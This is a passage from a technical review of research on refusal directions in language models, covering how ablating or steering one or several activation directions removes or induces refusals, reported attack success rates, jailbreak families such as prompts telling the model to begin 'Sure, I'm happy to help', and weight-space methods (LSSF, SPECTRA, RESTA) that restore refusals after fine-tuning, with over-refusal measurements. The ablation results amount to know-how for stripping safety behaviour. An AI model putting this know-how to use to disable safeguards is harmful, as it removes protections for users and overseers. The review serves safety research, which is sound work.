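Some evidence suggests that the direction also matters in unedited models. In a test of one string on one model, Qwen 1.8B, appending a string designed to defeat refusals to harmful requests lowered the activation along the direction to about the level of harmless requests, while a random string of the same length left it high. Arditi and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof and point out that the direction could represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

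### Smaller directions and cones

Pan and colleagues looked for further directions in the change that extra safety training made to Llama 3.1 8B. In the later layers, the largest direction predicted well whether the model would refuse, and removing it in one late layer eliminated refusals. To interpret the smaller directions, the researchers traced which words contributed most to each. One responded to "imagine", "fictional" and "hypothetical", and tended to weaken the largest direction. Another responded to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-playing jailbreaks.

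The best evidence that these smaller directions have separate functions comes from a direction associated with prompts that tell the model to begin "Sure, I'm happy to help". When Pan and colleagues removed it, the model stopped refusing one family of jailbreaks that uses this instruction but continued to refuse the others. They also suppressed most of the smaller directions together, leaving the dominant one unchanged, and the model refused less often. This result is harder to interpret because the activations moved further from those of harmless prompts, so the edit may have disrupted the model's processing without making harmful requests look harmless.

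In the same study, the best of the first 100 directions of the training-induced change predicted refusals almost as well as an ordinary refusal direction. When Pan and colleagues took directions from the trained model's activations instead, even the best one failed to predict refusals. This result is a reason for caution about methods that decompose raw activations.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by their effects. Their program adjusts a random direction until ablating it removes refusals, adding it produces them, and answers to harmless requests remain the same under ablation. The directions it found damaged TruthfulQA scores about 40% less than differences of means did. They then extended the search from one direction to a cone:

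λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0

The vectors b₁ to bₙ are perpendicular, and every direction in the cone, not just the edges, should control refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. As they added dimensions, gradually more of the directions sampled from the cone had little effect, and this happened sooner in smaller models.

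A five-dimensional cone is much smaller than a five-dimensional subspace. Ablating a direction is the same as ablating its opposite, so the result covers the cone and its mirror image, which are two of the 32 possible combinations of signs, or one sixteenth of the subspace. It does not cover mixtures such as b₁ − b₂, which projecting onto the whole subspace would also keep.

### How many directions an ablation needs

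The search for cones takes hours on a laptop. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, brought this down to seconds by training a small classifier f to tell activations on harmful requests from activations on harmless ones. The gradient ∇f(xᵢ) gives the direction in which the classifier's output changes fastest at activation xᵢ. The method averages the products of these gradients,

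M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

and takes the main directions of M. These are the leading singular vectors of a matrix with the gradients as its columns, so the method is closely related to SVD of activations but ranks directions by their use in classification instead of their size.

Winninger ablated one, three and five of these directions, and counted an attack as successful if the answer contained harmful information:

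| Model | Unedited | Difference of means | Winninger: 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1% | 65% | 77% | 75% | 96% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 20% | 80% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 2% | 51% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0% | 7% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0% | 6% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

Winninger concludes that one direction is insufficient in larger models. The Qwen 3 8B results support this, particularly since ablating up to ten random directions left that model's refusals unchanged. Size can't be the whole explanation, because one direction had a large effect in Qwen 2.5 7B. At 14B, even five directions had little effect. Refusal in that model may involve many more dimensions, or the method may have found the wrong ones. In the smallest model, ablating random directions alone raised attack success from 22% to 45%, so part of the effect there is probably general damage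 to the model.

The additional directions also worked poorly when Winninger used them for steering. Adding the second to Qwen 3 8B produced some refusals of harmless requests but soon made the model write nonsense, and the third, fourth and fifth had little or no effect. Winninger doesn't know whether this is due to a mistake in the implementation or the real structure of refusal. Winninger considers the unreliability of automatic judges the study's most serious limitation.

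### Why perpendicular directions can interact

If two directions r and v are perpendicular, ablating v leaves the amount of r unchanged:

rᵀ(x − vvᵀx) = rᵀx − (rᵀv)(vᵀx) = rᵀx

This holds only at the layer where the ablation takes place, because a later layer can read one direction and write to the other even when the two are orthogonal. Suppose v is the first coordinate of an activation and r is the second, and the next layer adds half of the first coordinate to the second. That layer turns an activation of (4, 1) into (4, 3). Ablating v first gives (0, 1), which the next layer leaves unchanged, so the amount of r is 1 instead of 3.

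Wollschläger and colleagues observed this in Gemma 2 2B. They found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference of means, and ablating either one reduced the presence of the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence, which requires that ablating one direction leave the activations' cosine similarity to the other unchanged at every layer. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

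Several directions met this criterion approximately and still removed refusals more often than random directions did, though each new one tended to be weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating them together worked better than ablating any one, and ablating four or more worked better than ablating the difference of means. Combining differences of means from several layers did not produce a similar improvement. Wollschläger and colleagues take this as evidence of separate mechanisms. I am more cautious, because two directions can leave each other's strength unchanged and still feed into the same later step. All the searches also used the same target answers, which were generated with the help of the difference of means.

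### Different directions with the same effect

Models decline requests for many reasons besides harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, by Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, covers 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, unqualified professional advice, questions that treat the model as a person, and requests too incomplete to answer. A difference of means gives one direction for each category. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular.

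Steering nevertheless had nearly the same effect whichever direction Joad and colleagues used. As they increased its strength, the model refused more of the prompts it should decline and also more of the benign ones (over-refusal). At the strength they report for Gemma, the 11 directions produced refusal rates of 92% to 100% and over-refusal rates of 93% to 100%. Rates this close to 100% could hide differences between directions, but Joad and colleagues describe a similar trade-off at lower strengths, with a slightly slower rise for some categories unrelated to safety. The wording of the refusals did differ by direction. Some directions led the model to mention illegality, and others led it to say that it was not human or had not understood.

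Ablation gave a different picture. In a pooled test of harmful prompts that the models had refused, most single-category directions removed less than a quarter of the refusals. A direction computed from all 11 categories removed 87% in Qwen, 70% in Llama and 81% in Gemma. (The paper also says that ablating its main safety direction made safety-related refusals collapse. That is hard to reconcile with the pooled test, in which the same direction removed only 2% to 14%.)

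A simple calculation shows how steering and ablation could differ in this way. Suppose each category's direction is c + sᵢ, where c is common to all 11 and sᵢ is peculiar to one, and suppose these parts are all perpendicular and equally long. Then:

- Any two of the directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, in the middle of the reported range.
- Each has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with c, so adding any of them pushes the activation well along c.
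- Ablating one of them removes only half of the energy along c.
- Averaging all 11 keeps c and shrinks the energy of the peculiar parts to one eleventh. Ablating the average removes 92% of the energy along c.

Real activations won't be this tidy, but Joad and colleagues found a core set of features shared across the categories and many others specific to one or a few.

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, found another reason why different directions act alike. They obtained refusal directions by three training methods and traced which connections between model components transmitted each direction's effect. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, the directions had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but their circuits (the sets of most important connections) overlapped by about 90%. A circuit found with one direction also reproduced most of the effect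 of another, whereas random circuits twice as large reproduced less than 10%. Later layers apparently respond to quite different directions through mostly the same connections. The comparison applies only to directions added at the same layer.

### What the counts measure

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) defines the dimension of a behaviour as the number of directions beyond which adding more improves neither ablation nor steering. By this definition, refusal of harmful requests was one-dimensional in Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. Several different single directions worked about equally well. This is compatible with Wollschläger and colleagues' cones, because many directions can control refusal even if any one of them is enough.

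In Llama, directions from SVD worked, but those from principal component analysis, which subtracts the average before applying SVD, were less effective. The data were differences between activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Their average is the refusal direction, so subtracting it removes that direction from the data.

Wang and colleagues got a different result when they told the models to refuse everything, including harmless questions. Even five directions could not control these refusals reliably. In Llama, ablation had little effect, and in Qwen it made the answers incoherent. Ablating the safety directions also did little to stop the refusals. Wang and colleagues conclude that general refusal has a richer geometry, but they computed its directions from finished responses and the safety directions from prompts. The five directions may have been poor choices, in which case the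 experiment doesn't show that refusal under instruction needs more than five.

*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) instead counts dimensions by variance. Explaining 80% of the variance took considerably more components for refusals of benign requests than for refusals of harmful ones. Like the energy share, this count doesn't depend on whether the components influence refusal.

Much of the dispute over the number of dimensions therefore comes from asking different questions. Arditi and colleagues asked whether a single direction can control refusal, Wollschläger and colleagues asked how many such directions exist, and Winninger asked how many an ablation must remove before a model complies. For typical chat models of up to about 8 billion parameters, one well-chosen direction is often enough to change most refusals of plainly harmful requests. The evidence for reasoning models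 is more limited, but Qwen 3 8B looks like a real exception.

### How safety training creates new directions

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, studied how a few directions could come to have this influence. They trained small models on an artificial language in which an instruction combines a task with something to perform it on. Neither part determines safety alone. "Design a bomb" is unsafe, while "design a cycle" and "provide the history of bombs" are safe. After teaching the models to follow instructions, Jain and colleagues applied three kinds of safety training and examined the change in an MLP weight matrix:

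ΔW = W after safety training − W before

The leading output directions of ΔW (its left singular vectors) were mostly perpendicular to those that contained 99% of the energy of the earlier weights. This was much less true of the weight change from ordinary instruction training. ΔW also acted mainly on unsafe inputs and had almost no effect on safe ones. In effect, safety training moved the activations of unsafe inputs into directions that the earlier weights had hardly used, which separated them from the activations of safe inputs. Within the unsafe group, one direction came to account for about 62% of the sum of the singular values, compared with 12% in the safe group.

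Jain and colleagues tested the influence of ΔW, the weight change from safety training, by adding αΔW to the weights W from before that training. Raising α from 0 to 1 increased the separation between safe and unsafe inputs. Raising it above 1 made models with the weakest form of safety training more resistant to jailbreaks while preserving performance on safe inputs. Successful jailbreaks in the artificial language produced activations close to those of safe inputs, so ΔW had little effect on them.

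This is encouraging for realignment, since correcting directions that ordinary processing hardly uses could leave other abilities mostly intact. The evidence from real models is less direct. Jain and colleagues found similar clusters and a similar pattern of weight changes in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, but for these models they compared chat versions with pretrained versions, so the differences include everything the models learned about following instructions and holding a conversation. Directions that were little used before safety training may also take on other functions during later fine-tuning.

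### From control to repair

These interventions show that a few directions can control refusal in a model whose weights are otherwise fixed. Realigning a fine-tuned model takes more than this control, because fine-tuning may weaken refusal somewhere else. In that case, restoring the directions may not bring refusals back, even though ablating them can remove refusals in the aligned model.

Steering comes closer to a repair, but a constant steering vector pushes the model toward refusing harmful and harmless requests alike. At the strengths Joad and colleagues report, accuracy in deciding which prompts to refuse stayed near 50%, about what a model would score by refusing everything. The effect of a useful correction has to depend on the request, as the effect of ΔW did in Jain and colleagues' small models.

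Ablation experiments also leave open whether a direction concerns only safety, and which part of safety it concerns. Good scores on a few benchmarks after ablation rule out only widespread damage. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* found different directions for the two. *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, summarises that work as showing that a jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful while complying with it. Restoring a harmfulness direction would do little for such a model, because it already represents the harm and fails at a later step.

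Experiments on a fixed model also do not establish that its directions keep their function after fine-tuning. They may not, since fine-tuning still removed many refusals when Wei and colleagues froze safety-critical weights to protect them. The remaining weights had changed, which may have changed how the model gets from a harmful request to an answer.

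## Repair trials with a projection built from activations

Repair trials test whether directions recorded in the aligned model can restore refusals after fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues presented a trial of their method, LSSF (low-rank safety subspace fusion), at the ACL conference in July 2025. LSSF finds directions much as ActSVD does, then applies the projection to a safety vector, which is the difference in weights between an aligned model and an unsafe version of it. This assumes that a subspace found in activations is also the right one for filtering a change in weights.

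### How LSSF builds the correction

To get a safety vector, Zhou and colleagues made a deliberately weakened copy of the aligned model by briefly fine-tuning it on harmful examples. They then subtracted the copy's weights from the aligned model's:

δ = W(aligned) − W(weakened)

This requires far fewer resources than safety training, because removing refusals takes little data. They expect δ to contain both a change that restores refusals and one that suppresses general ability, and they use the projection to keep only the first.

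The calibration set contains 128 harmful requests with the aligned model's refusals. From these, LSSF derives a projection P = UUᵀ for every weight matrix as ActSVD does, except that it standardises each token's outputs and uses a fast approximate SVD. The repair then adds the projected safety vector to the fine-tuned weights:

W(repaired) = W(fine-tuned) + αPδ

If P kept every direction and α were 1, this would be RESTA, an earlier method that adds the whole safety vector. LSSF therefore adds a filter to RESTA, so comparing the two should show what the filter contributes.

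LSSF omits the second projection, with which Wei and colleagues removed directions that ordinary answers also use, so P can still contain those directions.

### The entropy rule

Zhou and colleagues choose r, the number of directions that P keeps, separately for each matrix. Let pᵢ be the share of the total energy in direction i:

pᵢ = σᵢ² / (σ₁² + … + σₙ²)

The usual rule adds up these shares until they reach a threshold. LSSF adds up entropy terms instead:

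Hᵣ = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pᵣ log pᵣ)

It keeps the smallest r for which Hᵣ/Hₙ exceeds a threshold η. The two rules can disagree sharply, as the singular values 8 and 2 from the earlier worked example show:

| | Direction 1 | Direction 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 64 | 4 |
| Share of energy, p | 0.941 | 0.059 |
| −p log p | 0.057 | 0.167 |
| Share of entropy | 26% | 74% |

A threshold of 0.5 on the energy keeps only the first direction. The same threshold on the entropy keeps both, because the first direction contributes only 26% of the entropy. The entropy rule works better in this example because only the smaller direction was specific to refusal.

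It does so for reasons unrelated to refusal. The entropy term −p log p, where p is a direction's share of the energy, is largest when p is about 0.37, so a dominant direction can add much less to the total entropy than a long tail of small ones. Suppose one direction has 90% of the energy and 100 others share the remaining 10% equally. A 90% energy threshold keeps one direction, whereas an entropy threshold of 0.9 keeps 90 of the 101.

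Zhou and colleagues calculate the entropy using only the singular values of outputs on refusals, and interpret it as the density of safety information in a weight matrix. Outputs on other text, such as cooking recipes, would also have an entropy, so this interpretation needs a comparison between refusals and other text.

The rule also keeps many more directions than "low-rank" suggests. At η = 0.9, the threshold used in the tests of different model sizes, two attention matrices in layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B differed by more than 30 percentage points in the share of ranks they kept. At least one of them therefore kept over 30%. By comparison, the safety-critical part that Wei and colleagues isolated in Llama 2 made up about 2.5% of ranks.

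### Why the weighted matrix is no longer a projection

Before projecting the safety vector, Zhou and colleagues increase the influence of the leading directions. They multiply each singular vector uᵢ by a weight

αᵢ = 1 + (α₁ − 1)(σᵢ − σᵣ)/(σ₁ − σᵣ)

which falls from α₁ for the largest direction to 1 for the last one kept. Multiplying the weighted vectors by their own transpose gives

P′ = α₁²u₁u₁ᵀ + … + αᵣ²uᵣuᵣᵀ

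Every weight appears twice in the product, so P′ multiplies the part of δ along uᵢ by αᵢ². With singular values of 8 and 2 and α₁ = 1.5, the weights are 1.5 and 1, and P′ turns (1, 1) into (2.25, 1). A true projection leaves its own output unchanged when applied again, whereas P′ would turn (2.25, 1) into about (5.06, 1). P′ is a projection only when every weight is 1. Otherwise it selects directions and also amplifies the change along them, by a factor of 2.25 for the top direction at the setting of 1.5. (The repair formula has an α of its own in front of the projection. If that also equals 1.5, the total factor is about 3.4.)

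LSSF's amplification is greatest along the directions with the weakest evidence of being specific to safety. When Wei and colleagues removed only the top-ranked safety direction from each matrix, the model lost nearly all the general ability they measured. LSSF doesn't necessarily cause similar damage, because adding a small change along such a direction is a much milder edit than deleting it. But because the edit is so mild, good utility after the repair doesn't show that the subspace is separate from general ability.

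### Results on three tasks

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on three tasks, with 50,000 examples each. They used LoRA for two classification tasks, sorting news snippets into four categories (AG's News) and questions into ten topics (Yahoo Answers). For the third task, they used full fine-tuning on Chinese medical dialogues and scored the answers with BLEU, which measures how much their wording overlaps with a reference answer.

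The comparison included RESTA and two methods that act during fine-tuning. VLGuard mixes safety examples into the user's data. Lisa alternates between the user's data and safety data, with a penalty on how far the weights move in each phase. In each cell below, the first number is utility on the fine-tuning task (accuracy, or BLEU for the medical dialogues) and the second is the refusal rate on AdvBench:

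| Model and task | No repair | VLGuard | Lisa | RESTA | LSSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, news | 0.86 / 0.04 | 0.85 / 0.92 | 0.80 / 0.96 | 0.69 / 0.51 | 0.85 / 1.00 |
| Llama, Yahoo | 0.63 / 0.04 | 0.64 / 0.87 | 0.45 / 0.89 | 0.25 / 0.33 | 0.64 / 1.00 |
| Llama, medical | 0.44 / 0.11 | 0.42 / 0.98 | 0.21 / 0.94 | 0.18 / 0.91 | 0.42 / 0.99 |
| Qwen, news | 0.91 / 0.09 | 0.92 / 0.78 | 0.90 / 0.99 | 0.92 / 0.99 | 0.92 / 1.00 |
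| Qwen, Yahoo | 0.68 / 0.20 | 0.68 / 0.96 | 0.67 / 0.98 | 0.63 / 0.94 | 0.68 / 1.00 |
| Qwen, medical | 0.44 / 0.21 | 0.44 / 0.88 | 0.31 / 0.99 | 0.34 / 0.99 | 0.42 / 0.99 |

LSSF restored almost all refusals and lowered utility by at most 0.02. On Yahoo Answers, for example, Llama's refusal rate rose from 0.04 to 1.00 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.64. The repair also generalised to HarmfulQA and CATQA, two collections of harmful questions that were not the source of the calibration requests, with refusal rates between 0.93 and 1.00 in every trial. VLGuard did well on AdvBench, but its refusal rate on CATQA was only 0.13 to 0.34.

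On Yahoo Answers, Llama repaired with RESTA did badly on both utility and safety, so the result is hard to interpret as a trade-off between them. Its accuracy of 0.25 was closer to guessing (0.10) than to the unrepaired model's accuracy, and it refused only a third of AdvBench prompts. Applying the full safety vector at weight 1 seems to have changed this model too much. Zhou and colleagues report RESTA only at that weight, whereas they varied both of LSSF's settings, so a smaller weight might have narrowed the gap between the two methods.

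Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SLDR*, support the comparison with Lisa. They also found that Lisa reduced Llama 3.1's accuracy on AG's News, from 83.0% to 70.4%. Qwen 2.5 lost about one percentage point on a different classification task. The group did not test LSSF, so LSSF's own results still have not been checked by another group.

The refusal rates come from Llama Guard, a model that labels each answer safe or unsafe (a later section covers its reliability), so they can include safe answers that aren't refusals. For example, if a model trained to sort news into categories answers a harmful request with a category name, Llama Guard will probably label the answer safe.

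### Harmful examples in the fine-tuning data

Zhou and colleagues introduce LSSF partly in response to the finding that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, but the training set in their trials combined the task data with 500 harmful examples, according to the appendix. This explains why refusals fell as low as 4%.

The harmful examples in the task data make the repair easier than it would be after harmless fine-tuning. The safety vector is the weight change caused by training on harmful examples, with the sign reversed, so adding it undoes a kind of training that the fine-tuned model is known to have had. The harmful examples behind the vector and those in the task data both came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of requests with rated answers, and nothing in the paper rules out overlap between the two sets. If harmless data weakens refusals by changing the weights in some other way,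 the same vector may help much less.

The repair was robust in this setting. For Llama on Yahoo Answers, the researchers varied the mixture by drawing harmful sets of 500, 2,500 and 25,000 examples, and found no significant change in accuracy or refusals after the repair. They got similar results when they varied the amount of safety data. These results are useful to a provider worried about a few malicious examples hidden in a customer's data, but they don't show how well LSSF repairs the accidental damage that most users are likely to cause.

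### Which settings matter

The number of calibration requests made little difference beyond a low minimum. For Llama on Yahoo Answers, 16 requests already restored every refusal on AdvBench but reduced accuracy to 0.54. With 32 to 512 requests, accuracy was 0.63 or 0.64 and refusal rates were at least 0.99 on all three tests. One would expect this if refusals occupy a stable subspace, but also if the leading directions were common to most English text, because a modest sample would be enough to find those too.

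Model size also made little difference. With η = 0.9 and a leading weight of 1.5, Qwen models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters had refusal rates between 0.93 and 1.00 on the two classification tasks. Their accuracy was 0.92 on news and 0.67 to 0.69 on Yahoo Answers.

The threshold and the leading weight had much larger effects. With all weights at 1, the refusal rate rose gradually as Zhou and colleagues raised η, and approached 100% only when η was above 0.8. With η fixed at 0.5, the repaired model was still fairly unsafe at a leading weight of 1, and its refusal rate came close to the aligned model's only when that weight was above 2.5. BLEU declined slightly in both cases.

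They take this as evidence that the projection captures the main direction in which safety drifts. But raising η adds more of the safety vector, and raising the weight amplifies the part already included. At a weight of 2.5, the factor on the top direction is 6.25. Both experiments enlarge the correction, and either could restore more refusals even if the directions had no particular connection to safety. If the safety information lay in a few leading directions, a low threshold should have been enough without amplification.

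### The JailJudge test

Zhou and colleagues also tested more directly, without a downstream task, whether the filter separates safety from general ability. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on JailJudge, a collection of jailbreaks, to make it refuse more reliably. The difference between the new and original weights is again a safety vector. They compared the model containing the full vector with one made by adding only the projected vector to the original weights.

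They also tried DARE, which deletes entries of the vector at random and scales up the rest to compensate. The scores below are for full fine-tuning. The first two columns are refusal rates, on jailbreaks and on AdvBench. The others measure programming (MBPP), school mathematics (GSM8K), varied reasoning tasks (BBH), knowledge (MMLU) and following instructions (IFEval):

| Llama 3.1 8B | Jailbreaks | AdvBench | MBPP | GSM8K | BBH | MMLU | IFEval |
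|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.81 | 0.87 | 59.2 | 82.8 | 68.3 | 69.1 | 81.7 |
| With full vector | 0.92 | 0.98 | 57.4 | 81.0 | 20.0 | 69.1 | 35.0 |
| With DARE | 0.92 | 0.98 | 57.4 | 81.0 | 20.0 | 69.1 | 45.9 |
| With projected vector | 0.92 | 0.98 | 59.4 | 84.5 | 68.5 | 69.2 | 81.9 |

The projected vector gave the same gain in refusals as the full one without the collapse in BBH and IFEval. The same happened in the LoRA version, where BBH fell to 31.4 with the full vector but was 68.2 with the projected one. These results are the best evidence in the paper that the filter does something useful, because a filter would have reduced both the useful and harmful effects of training if they were spread evenly over all directions and grew in proportion to the size of the change.

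The pattern of losses suggests that training on JailJudge may mostly have changed how the model presents its answers. The model kept 81% on school mathematics and its full score on MMLU, so it is unlikely to have lost its ability to reason. IFEval checks whether answers obey explicit instructions, many of them about format, and BBH scores depend on giving an answer in a form the scoring program recognises. If the change was mostly one of style, removing it with the projection is still worth doing, but it is weaker evidence that safety is separate from general ability.

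The size of the change may again explain the result. The original model already refused 87% of AdvBench, so it had little room to improve, and a small part of the safety vector might have been enough. Damage to instruction following might appear only with a larger change. DARE can't test this, because its rescaling keeps the vector the same on average. Its scores equal those of the full vector on every test except IFEval, where it lost about 11 fewer points. Adding a fraction of the full vector, such as 30%, would have been a simple test.

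### Do the safety vector and the activations share a subspace?

For the filter to work as Zhou and colleagues describe, the leading directions of the activations must contain the refusal-restoring part of the safety vector and leave out the part that damages ability. An appendix offers a proof. It starts by writing the aligned weights as a sum:

W = W(unsafe) + τ + τ̂

Here τ is the part of the safety vector that makes the model safe, and τ̂ is the part that suppresses general ability. The argument then goes as follows:

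1. On the recorded inputs X, the outputs are W(unsafe)X + τX + τ̂X.
2. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the best low-rank approximation keeps the largest components of these outputs.
3. The largest components are those associated with τ.
4. Because τ̂ has no influence on safety, it is not among them.

The first two steps are correct. The other two are assertions that the theorem does not support, because it ranks components only by size.

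The third step is also implausible, because the largest term in the sum is almost certainly W(unsafe)X. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) compares the weights of Llama 3.1 8B before and after all its instruction and safety training, and finds a difference with a norm about 4.5% of the weights' norm, or 0.2% when both norms are squared. A brief run on harmful examples probably changes the weights even less. The effect on outputs can be proportionally larger if the change is concentrated on the inputs that refusals use, but it would have to be extremely concentrated to exceed the effect of what the model learned in pretraining.

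The projection can remove the safety change it is meant to keep. Suppose the unsafe weights produce (4, 0) for every token, and safety training adds (0, 0.18), which is 0.045 times as long. Ignoring standardisation, every recorded output is (4, 0.18), and the only singular vector is about (0.999, 0.045). Projecting onto this vector keeps only 0.2% of the safety change's energy, but it would keep almost all of a change of the same size along the first output, which all text uses.

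Large directions may be nearly the same for all inputs. Some tokens have activations far larger than the rest, and *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the direction of these massive activations barely changes between tasks. LSSF standardises each token's outputs, which limits how far one such token can dominate, but directions that many tokens share can still rank first.

The mathematics of training gives no general reason to expect a match either. One step of gradient descent changes W by a multiple of

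g₁x₁ᵀ + g₂x₂ᵀ + …

where xₜ is the input at token t and gₜ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output there. The change reads from the directions of the inputs and writes to the directions of the gradients. LSSF filters the written side, using the directions in which Wxₜ is large. A gradient shows where a small change in the output would alter the loss most, and the output may be tiny in that direction.

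None of this proves that the subspaces are unrelated in real models. They could overlap for reasons the appendix doesn't give, and the overlap is easy to measure as the share of the safety vector's energy that survives the projection:

‖Pδ‖² / ‖δ‖²

A random r-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space keeps a share of r/d on average, so a share well above that would support the claim. Zhou and colleagues do not report the share. They also conclude that the subspace stays largely unchanged during fine-tuning, but they infer this from the repair's success and compute the subspace only in the aligned model.

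### The missing controls

The trials include no random projection of equal rank. Ordinarily a random subspace would be expected to do very little. It might do quite a lot here, because LSSF keeps so many directions. Averaged over all random subspaces of r dimensions, the projection is

(r/d) × I

so a random filter that keeps 30% of the directions adds, on average, 30% of the full safety vector. This could restore many refusals while sparing the model the damage that RESTA causes at full strength. Without the comparison, no one can tell how much of LSSF's success comes from its choice of directions and how much from adding less of the vector.

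Ponkshe and colleagues built a control of this kind for their study of weight changes by replacing the alignment matrix with a random one of the same dimensions before applying SVD. However, subspaces of equal rank can still differ in how much of a model's activity they carry. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of how narrow fine-tuning can make models misbehave broadly, points out that a random subspace carries much less of this activity than one chosen for being active. A better control would also match that share. For LSSF, one could take the same number of leading directions from ordinary answers and scale the correction to the same size. If these directions repaired the model equally well, LSSF's success would not depend on having recorded refusals.

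The paper also doesn't test for over-refusal. A model that refused every request would score 1.00 on all three safety tests. The repaired models didn't do that, since they still classified news, and the model in the JailJudge test still followed ordinary instructions. But none of the benchmarks focuses on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a computer process, which a correction toward refusing is most likely to affect.

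### A repair that injects the refusal direction

Over-refusal and the role of the projection both get some attention in another repair trial. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, propose SPECTRA, which needs no weakened copy of the model. It takes the refusal direction r from the aligned model and a projection UUᵀ from the fine-tuned model's activations on harmful prompts, then changes up to two weight matrices in one layer:

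W′ = W + αrrᵀUUᵀW

The edit adds α(rᵀUUᵀh)r to the output h = Wx. It amplifies refusal activity that the layer still produces, so it works only if some of that activity survived fine-tuning.

Chhabra and colleagues applied SPECTRA to publicly available medical, legal and financial versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B. These models had not been fine-tuned on harmful examples for the experiment, which makes the trial more realistic than LSSF's. The table gives attack success rates before and after the edit. GCG is an attack that appends an optimised string to each request:

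| Model | AdvBench | GCG | Harmful requests in the model's field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, medical | 0% → 0% | 31% → 6% | 28.8% → 11.6% |
| Llama, law | 0% → 0% | 66% → 43% | 17.0% → 6.5% |
| Llama, finance | 0% → 0% | 62% → 47% | 8.5% → 7.1% |
| Gemma, medical | 1% → 0% | 36% → 0% | 20.0% → 5.4% |
| Gemma, finance | 21% → 0% | 66% → 1% | 71.8% → 7.0% |

The Llama models had lost none of their refusals on AdvBench in ordinary use, so there was nothing to repair on that test. SPECTRA mostly made them harder to attack and more likely to decline harmful requests in their own field. It is unclear whether this restored the aligned models' behaviour or went beyond it, because the comparison does not include those models. Only the financial Gemma was badly damaged before the repair. It improved the most but lost 5 points on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, and 3.5 on a test of logical inference.

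To measure over-refusal, the researchers gave each model 1,000 ordinary Alpaca instructions before and after the edit. False refusals rose by 0.2 percentage points on average and by 1.3 points in the worst case, which was again the financial Gemma. The small increase rules out a general tendency to refuse, though few Alpaca instructions are near the boundary between harmless and harmful.

The projection keeps even more directions than "low-rank" suggests in LSSF. It keeps about half of the ranks for the medical and financial Llama models and three quarters for the legal one. Chhabra and colleagues argue that the projection confines the edit to harmful prompts because outputs on benign prompts should mostly lie outside the subspace, but this seems unlikely with so many directions kept. They found that the edit responds much more strongly to harmful prompts than to harmless ones at the last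 token of the prompt. But r is the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, so some of this selectivity would remain without the projection.

The projection made little difference to safety in one comparison that comes close to isolating its effect, although the full method used values of α about five times as large. In the medical Llama model, injecting r without the projection reduced GCG's success from 31% to 4%, and the full method reduced it to 6%. Under attacks that manipulate how the model samples its words, success fell from 18.4% to 10.8% without the projection and to 9.6% with it. The projection's main purpose is to protect other abilities, but the researchers report neither utility nor false refusals for the version without it. They also did not test a random subspace.

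In the fine-tuned medical model, the edited layer's output along the refusal direction was about a quarter smaller than in the aligned model. Almost all of this loss came from weaker inputs from earlier layers, rather than from changes to the layer's own weights. SPECTRA compensates for the loss but doesn't repair its source.

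## Repair trials with other projections and corrections

Several repair methods restore refusals without building a projection from activations. They use weight differences, a single safety example, steering or a separate filter. If these methods do as well as LSSF with similar resources, recording and decomposing activations adds little benefit.

### Adding the whole safety vector

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, introduced RESTA, the method that LSSF extends. They treat fine-tuning as the change that the user's task needs plus a step of unknown length λ against a safety vector δ:

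W(fine-tuned) = W(aligned) + task change − λδ

Adding γδ leaves an error of −(λ − γ)δ, which disappears if γ equals λ. The method includes no way to estimate λ, and Bhardwaj and colleagues used γ = 0.5 throughout. The formula also holds only if fine-tuning weakens safety along the same δ whatever the data.

Bhardwaj and colleagues made an unsafe copy of Llama 2 7B Chat by training it on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. They computed δ from this copy so that δ would not include what alignment had taught the model about being helpful.

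They tested the vector on models fine-tuned for programming, mathematics and instructions in three languages. On three existing sets of harmful requests, the repair reduced the average share of harmful answers from 18.6% to 5.1% in LoRA models and from 9.2% to about 1.5% in fully fine-tuned models. The 5.1% comes from a version that first applies DARE to the fine-tuning update. Task scores fell by a relative average of 2.4% in LoRA models and 0.5% in fully fine-tuned models, which amounts to less than one point. The repair transferred less well to Chinese translations of harmful questions, where the LoRA models' rate fell from 55.1% to 37.8%, compared with 15.3% for the original Llama.

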